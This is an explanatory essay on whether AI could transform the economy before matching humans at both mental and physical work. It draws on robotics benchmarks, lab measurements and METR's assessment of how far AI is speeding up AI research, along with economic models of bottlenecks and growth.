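Robots have recently improved faster than some specialists expected. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday challenges, such as spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and using a key. Physical Intelligence's robots managed many of them within months, with an average success rate of about 52%. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away but now says at least six, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

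Better use of existing models may also bring quick gains. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) left a robot model unchanged and improved the system that directs it. On simulated household tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, the improved system succeeded 71.3% of the time, versus 40.1% for the best rival. General language models can generate practice data for smaller, faster robot models. In *CAPEX*, the learning method cut the cost of a successful counter-to-cabinet demonstration from $14.57 to $1.43. If such methods work on real robots, the shortage of data could ease much sooner than through teleoperation alone.

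Deploying more robots would also produce more data, which could improve the next models and make it worthwhile to deploy still more. Rivière and Denain see early signs in robotics of a shift that language models have already gone through, when broad training began to outperform training for a single task. A problem can seem very hard for decades and then see rapid progress within a few years, as happened in computer vision.

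Reliability is the main reason for doubt. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Some robots, such as those that fold towels, won't need that long because their mistakes do no harm. A robot that cooks or lifts a patient has to meet a standard much closer to a self-driving car's, and a success rate of 52% or even 95% falls far short of it.

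## Could AI be transformative before it is human-level in both mental and physical work?

AI could probably be transformative before it is human-level in both mental and physical work. None of the machines behind the industrial revolution came close to matching a person. A steam engine could turn a shaft and a spinning machine could make thread, but neither could do much else. It is less clear whether AI that is strong at mental work and weak at physical work could cause a change on that scale. That depends on how much the economy can grow while physical work stays slow, and on whether AI can speed up research enough to remove that limit. Human-level ability wouldn't guarantee a transformation either, because people would also have to pay for it, allow it and take responsibility for its mistakes.

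### Arguments that AI doesn't need every human ability

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows for several routes, and in essays from 2021 he put most weight on AI that automates scientific and technological research. He argues that for thousands of years, more people meant more new ideas, new ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people, so growth gradually sped up. This loop weakened once richer families stopped having more children. AI that does research could restore the loop, because a company with more money can run more copies of a program almost at once, whereas a human scientist takes decades to raise and train.

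Such AI could lack many human abilities, such as teaching a class, comforting a patient or cooking. But research also includes physical work, such as testing a chemist's idea in a flask. The argument is therefore strongest for fields where experiments run on computers, such as AI research. In other fields, the AI would need capable robots or human technicians. Advice from language models didn't reliably help novices in the laboratory in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

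Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a different example in her 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI. Her "virtual professional" is a program that can do the work of a skilled person who works remotely through a computer. It could not do physical work itself, but it could direct people who do and design machines. Cotra counted AI as transformative if it would raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year (at 25%, output doubles roughly every three years), provided that people used it wherever it was worth using. This condition sets aside most of the reasons why a capable system might have little effect.

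A virtual professional matches people at a wide range of mental work, but some AI could have a large impact with far fewer abilities. A military system that could locate every nuclear submarine might upset the balance between the great powers even if it could do little other mental work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call such a system narrowly transformative, like nuclear weapons, unless its effects spread well beyond warfare.

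These arguments show that AI could be transformative without full human-level ability, but not that it will be. AI research is the best place to look for evidence, because nearly all of the work is mental and the companies that do it have started to publish figures.

### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

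Later that month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

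None of these figures measures progress directly. For example, a researcher who sets four agents to work on the same bad idea for a day adds four agent-days to OpenAI's total. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It says computing power is another limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June, Claude was already writing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

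Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. The gains in engineering are easier to see. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

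The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an outside test with less favorable results, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, though they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the March 2026 record and up to $10,000 to improve it, but they made only small contributions.

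By then, people had found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. The robot can save a lot of time in a fresh orchard but very little in one that people have mostly picked.

### Whether the pace has doubled

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. In spring 2026, the company thought it was far from that point. Its staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

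By November, Anthropic had changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus, filed on 10 November, which said the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its general pace of improvement and its expectations for later models, not on evidence from the models it already had. The documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model hasn't met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of the threshold, so statements from before and after the change may not apply the same standard.

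METR has made the most thorough outside assessment, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers that share very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly less than double.

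METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic already had models in mid-July that crossed its early-warning threshold.

There are good reasons for caution about the doubling. The benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the cuts make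 METR's work harder to check.

Staff at Anthropic reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal with the company's best internal model. That was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

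Even accurate answers wouldn't mean that research was going 12 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and says another group's model puts the figure at around eight. Anthropic's estimate in the spring implied about 40. If the 12-fold reports were right, METR's estimate of the overall pace would put the speedup needed to double progress between eight and 40 times. But people who use a new tool all day may easily overestimate how much it helps them.

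### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A single doubling of pace wouldn't necessarily lead to another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

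The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach the same ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

To measure AI ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, or 6.5 when expressed in the units of the formula. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive:

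1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

At exactly that level, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI just useful enough to produce another 1%, and the loop renews itself.

The effect of AI ability on research is the least certain of the three quantities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the period between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In February 2025, AI's effect on engineering productivity wasn't clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the leading Claude model at that time. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). A 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to further improvements of about 0.6%, 0.3% and so on, until the effect faded.

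The fourfold gain is probably too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest value may be higher. The answer could also change quickly. If productivity did double after Mythos 5, as the polls at Anthropic suggest, the loop would be strong enough as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). The polls are informal and deserve little weight, but they make it hard to treat 9% as current. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration a loose first draft in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

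It may also be hard to tell when the loop has become strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, the change to self-amplifying progress isn't tied to a particular level of ability and can happen before anyone sees an acceleration. Rapid progress can also occur without this change. METR's doubling could therefore reflect either a lasting acceleration or a temporary boost.

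Cunningham and colleagues think temporary boosts are likely because AI will help more with some parts of the work than with others. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI improves only one. As that process becomes very cheap, the other accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost, so further improvements to the first make little difference. Some processes also have natural limits. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

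### When mental work has to wait for physical work

The same difficulty could arise across the whole economy. An architect can use AI to draw ten times as many plans, but if there are no more builders and they work no faster, most of the plans won't be built. Economists call such tasks complementary, because each is worth more when there is more of the other. The slow task is the weak link that limits total output.

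The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of input can replace another. A low value means that the economy needs both in fairly fixed proportions. Suppose output Y depends equally on mental work M and physical work P:

Y = (½M^r + ½P^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) / s

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, and M, P and Y all start at 1. When s is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

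Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/P)

If AI makes mental work ten times as productive and everything else stays the same, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times its old level. Even unlimited mental work would only double output, because 1/M can't fall below zero. When s is 1, the formula becomes the square root of M × P. The same tenfold gain then raises output by a factor of about 3.2, and output can keep growing without limit as M grows.

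Doubling output would be a very large change, but not obviously a transformative one, because an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years anyway. Whether it was transformative would depend largely on how soon the doubling came and whether growth then returned to normal.

The example holds a lot fixed. The table shows what happens when some of it changes.

| What changes | Output if s = 0.5 | Output if s = 1 |
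|---|---|---|
| Mental work ×10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Mental work unlimited | 2 | No limit |
| Mental work ×10, and workers move to where they add most | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Mental work unlimited, and everyone moves to physical work | 4 | No limit |
| Mental work ×10, and mental tasks grow to 70% of the total | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Mental work ×10 and physical work ×2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Mental and physical work both ×10 | 10 | 10 |

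**Moving workers** helps when s is 0.5 because physical work is scarce. If the workforce starts out evenly split, about three-quarters of it ends up in physical jobs. With unlimited mental work, everyone could do physical work, which would double the amount of physical work and raise the ceiling from 2 to 4. This assumes that people who switch to physical jobs are as good at them as anyone else and that there are enough tools for everyone, so the real gain would be smaller and slower.

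New tasks could raise or lower output. Video calls replace some business trips, and a drug that prevents a disease replaces operations and nursing. Changes like these reduce the economy's dependence on physical work. But if people spend their extra income on restaurant meals and personal care, physical tasks will make up a larger share and the ceiling will fall.

AI-designed machines would raise the ceiling most directly, because they make physical work more productive. Current robots are poor at handling varied objects, but a machine doesn't need human-like hands to be productive. A combine harvester, for example, does the work of many people with scythes. AI could design better machines for particular jobs, or buildings that are easier to put together, long before a robot could work as a general builder.

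The result depends heavily on s, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Substitution also tends to get easier over time, as firms redesign their products and methods. The ceiling would then be a good guide to the first few years after a breakthrough in mental work, but not to the following decades.

### Economic models of rapid growth

Models that predict explosive growth and models that predict a modest rise often contain the same forces at different strengths. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how diminishing returns slow research while self-improvement speeds it up.

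Money can strengthen the second force. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Davidson and others, show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so progress could accelerate even if neither was strong enough alone. Their estimate of 9% per index point gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration. The economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4, and nobody has measured them well enough to tell whether they do. They are also slower, because a company has to sell its product and build data centres before it benefits.

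The case against explosive growth rests partly on a distinction between narrow and broad abilities. AI research needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, and a computer can often check such improvements quickly. AI could therefore keep improving at AI research while making slow progress in work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might produce breakthroughs in mathematics or computational chemistry but leave most of the economy growing at its usual rate. They add that narrow acceleration could still lead to broad acceleration, for instance if an AI system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

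Even AI research depends on physical work, since someone has to build the chip factories, power stations and data centres. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, which need more chips. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its view several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

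### Why ability alone wouldn't be enough

AI that matched people at every mental and physical task could still have little effect if it cost too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. At that price, most employers would keep their staff. Heavy use of advanced AI can already be expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. A company might pay that to speed up a leading AI researcher, but not to answer routine customer emails.

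Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies that firms would need about 0.6% less labour. These expectations are far below Cotra's standard of 20% to 30% growth a year. However, executives may not know how much their employees use AI, and a survey about the past three years mostly covers weaker models.

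Software is one field where activity has clearly increased. By mid-2026, programmers and AI agents were saving about 275 million changes a week on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and Claude Code alone made 4.5% of the public ones, according to The Next Web. But a change doesn't necessarily improve a program, and even an improved program has little value if nobody wants it.

Economic statistics can also miss real benefits. Researchers led by Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users was substantially larger than chatbot companies' revenue. Many people pay little or nothing for a chatbot, so much of what they gain doesn't appear in GDP.

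Unreliable work is another reason for the small effect on jobs. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude could perform, based on how important each task was and how often Claude succeeded at it. For example, if Claude attempts tasks that make up 80% of a job and succeeds at 60% of them, it covers about 48% of the job. Claude did well on much of the work done by data entry clerks and database architects, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer.

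Regulation, such as the licensing rules for lawyers, can hold back even a reliable AI system. AI might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but regulators will want trials in patients. Those take years, partly because diseases and side effects take time to appear, and more intelligence can't do much to shorten that time.

Liability has a similar effect. An employer who is responsible for mistakes, as the lawyers in *Mata* were, has good reason to pay someone to check AI's work, and the time this takes limits the savings even when the work is sound.

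These obstacles may delay a transformation more than they prevent one. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to reorganise buildings designed around steam engines. Competition also pushes firms and governments to adopt technology their rivals are using. AI laboratories face the fewest obstacles, since they can use a new model in their own research before it goes on sale. A large acceleration in AI research could therefore come well before most other workplaces change much.

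### What a cheap exam pass adds

A language model's bar exam pass shows, at most, that AI can readily supply one input to legal work, the kind of professional knowledge the exam tests. How much this helps depends on how much a lack of that knowledge was limiting the work. Suppose a lawyer spends 20% of the day recalling or looking up the law, and the rest meeting clients, investigating facts, negotiating and checking documents. If recalling and looking up the law took no time, the lawyer could handle 1.25 times as many cases (1 / 0.8). For much larger gains, AI would have to help with the other 80%, and an exam pass is weak evidence that it can.

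An exam result is also weak evidence about whether AI could become transformative by speeding up AI research. That depends mainly on how much each new model speeds up the development of the next, and METR had to study a company's internal records for 11 weeks to make even a rough estimate of the change in pace.

Cheap legal knowledge might matter more to people who aren't lawyers than to lawyers. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can now ask a model whether an eviction notice is valid. The answer may be wrong, and the tenant may leave out an important fact, but tenants in this position often got no advice before.
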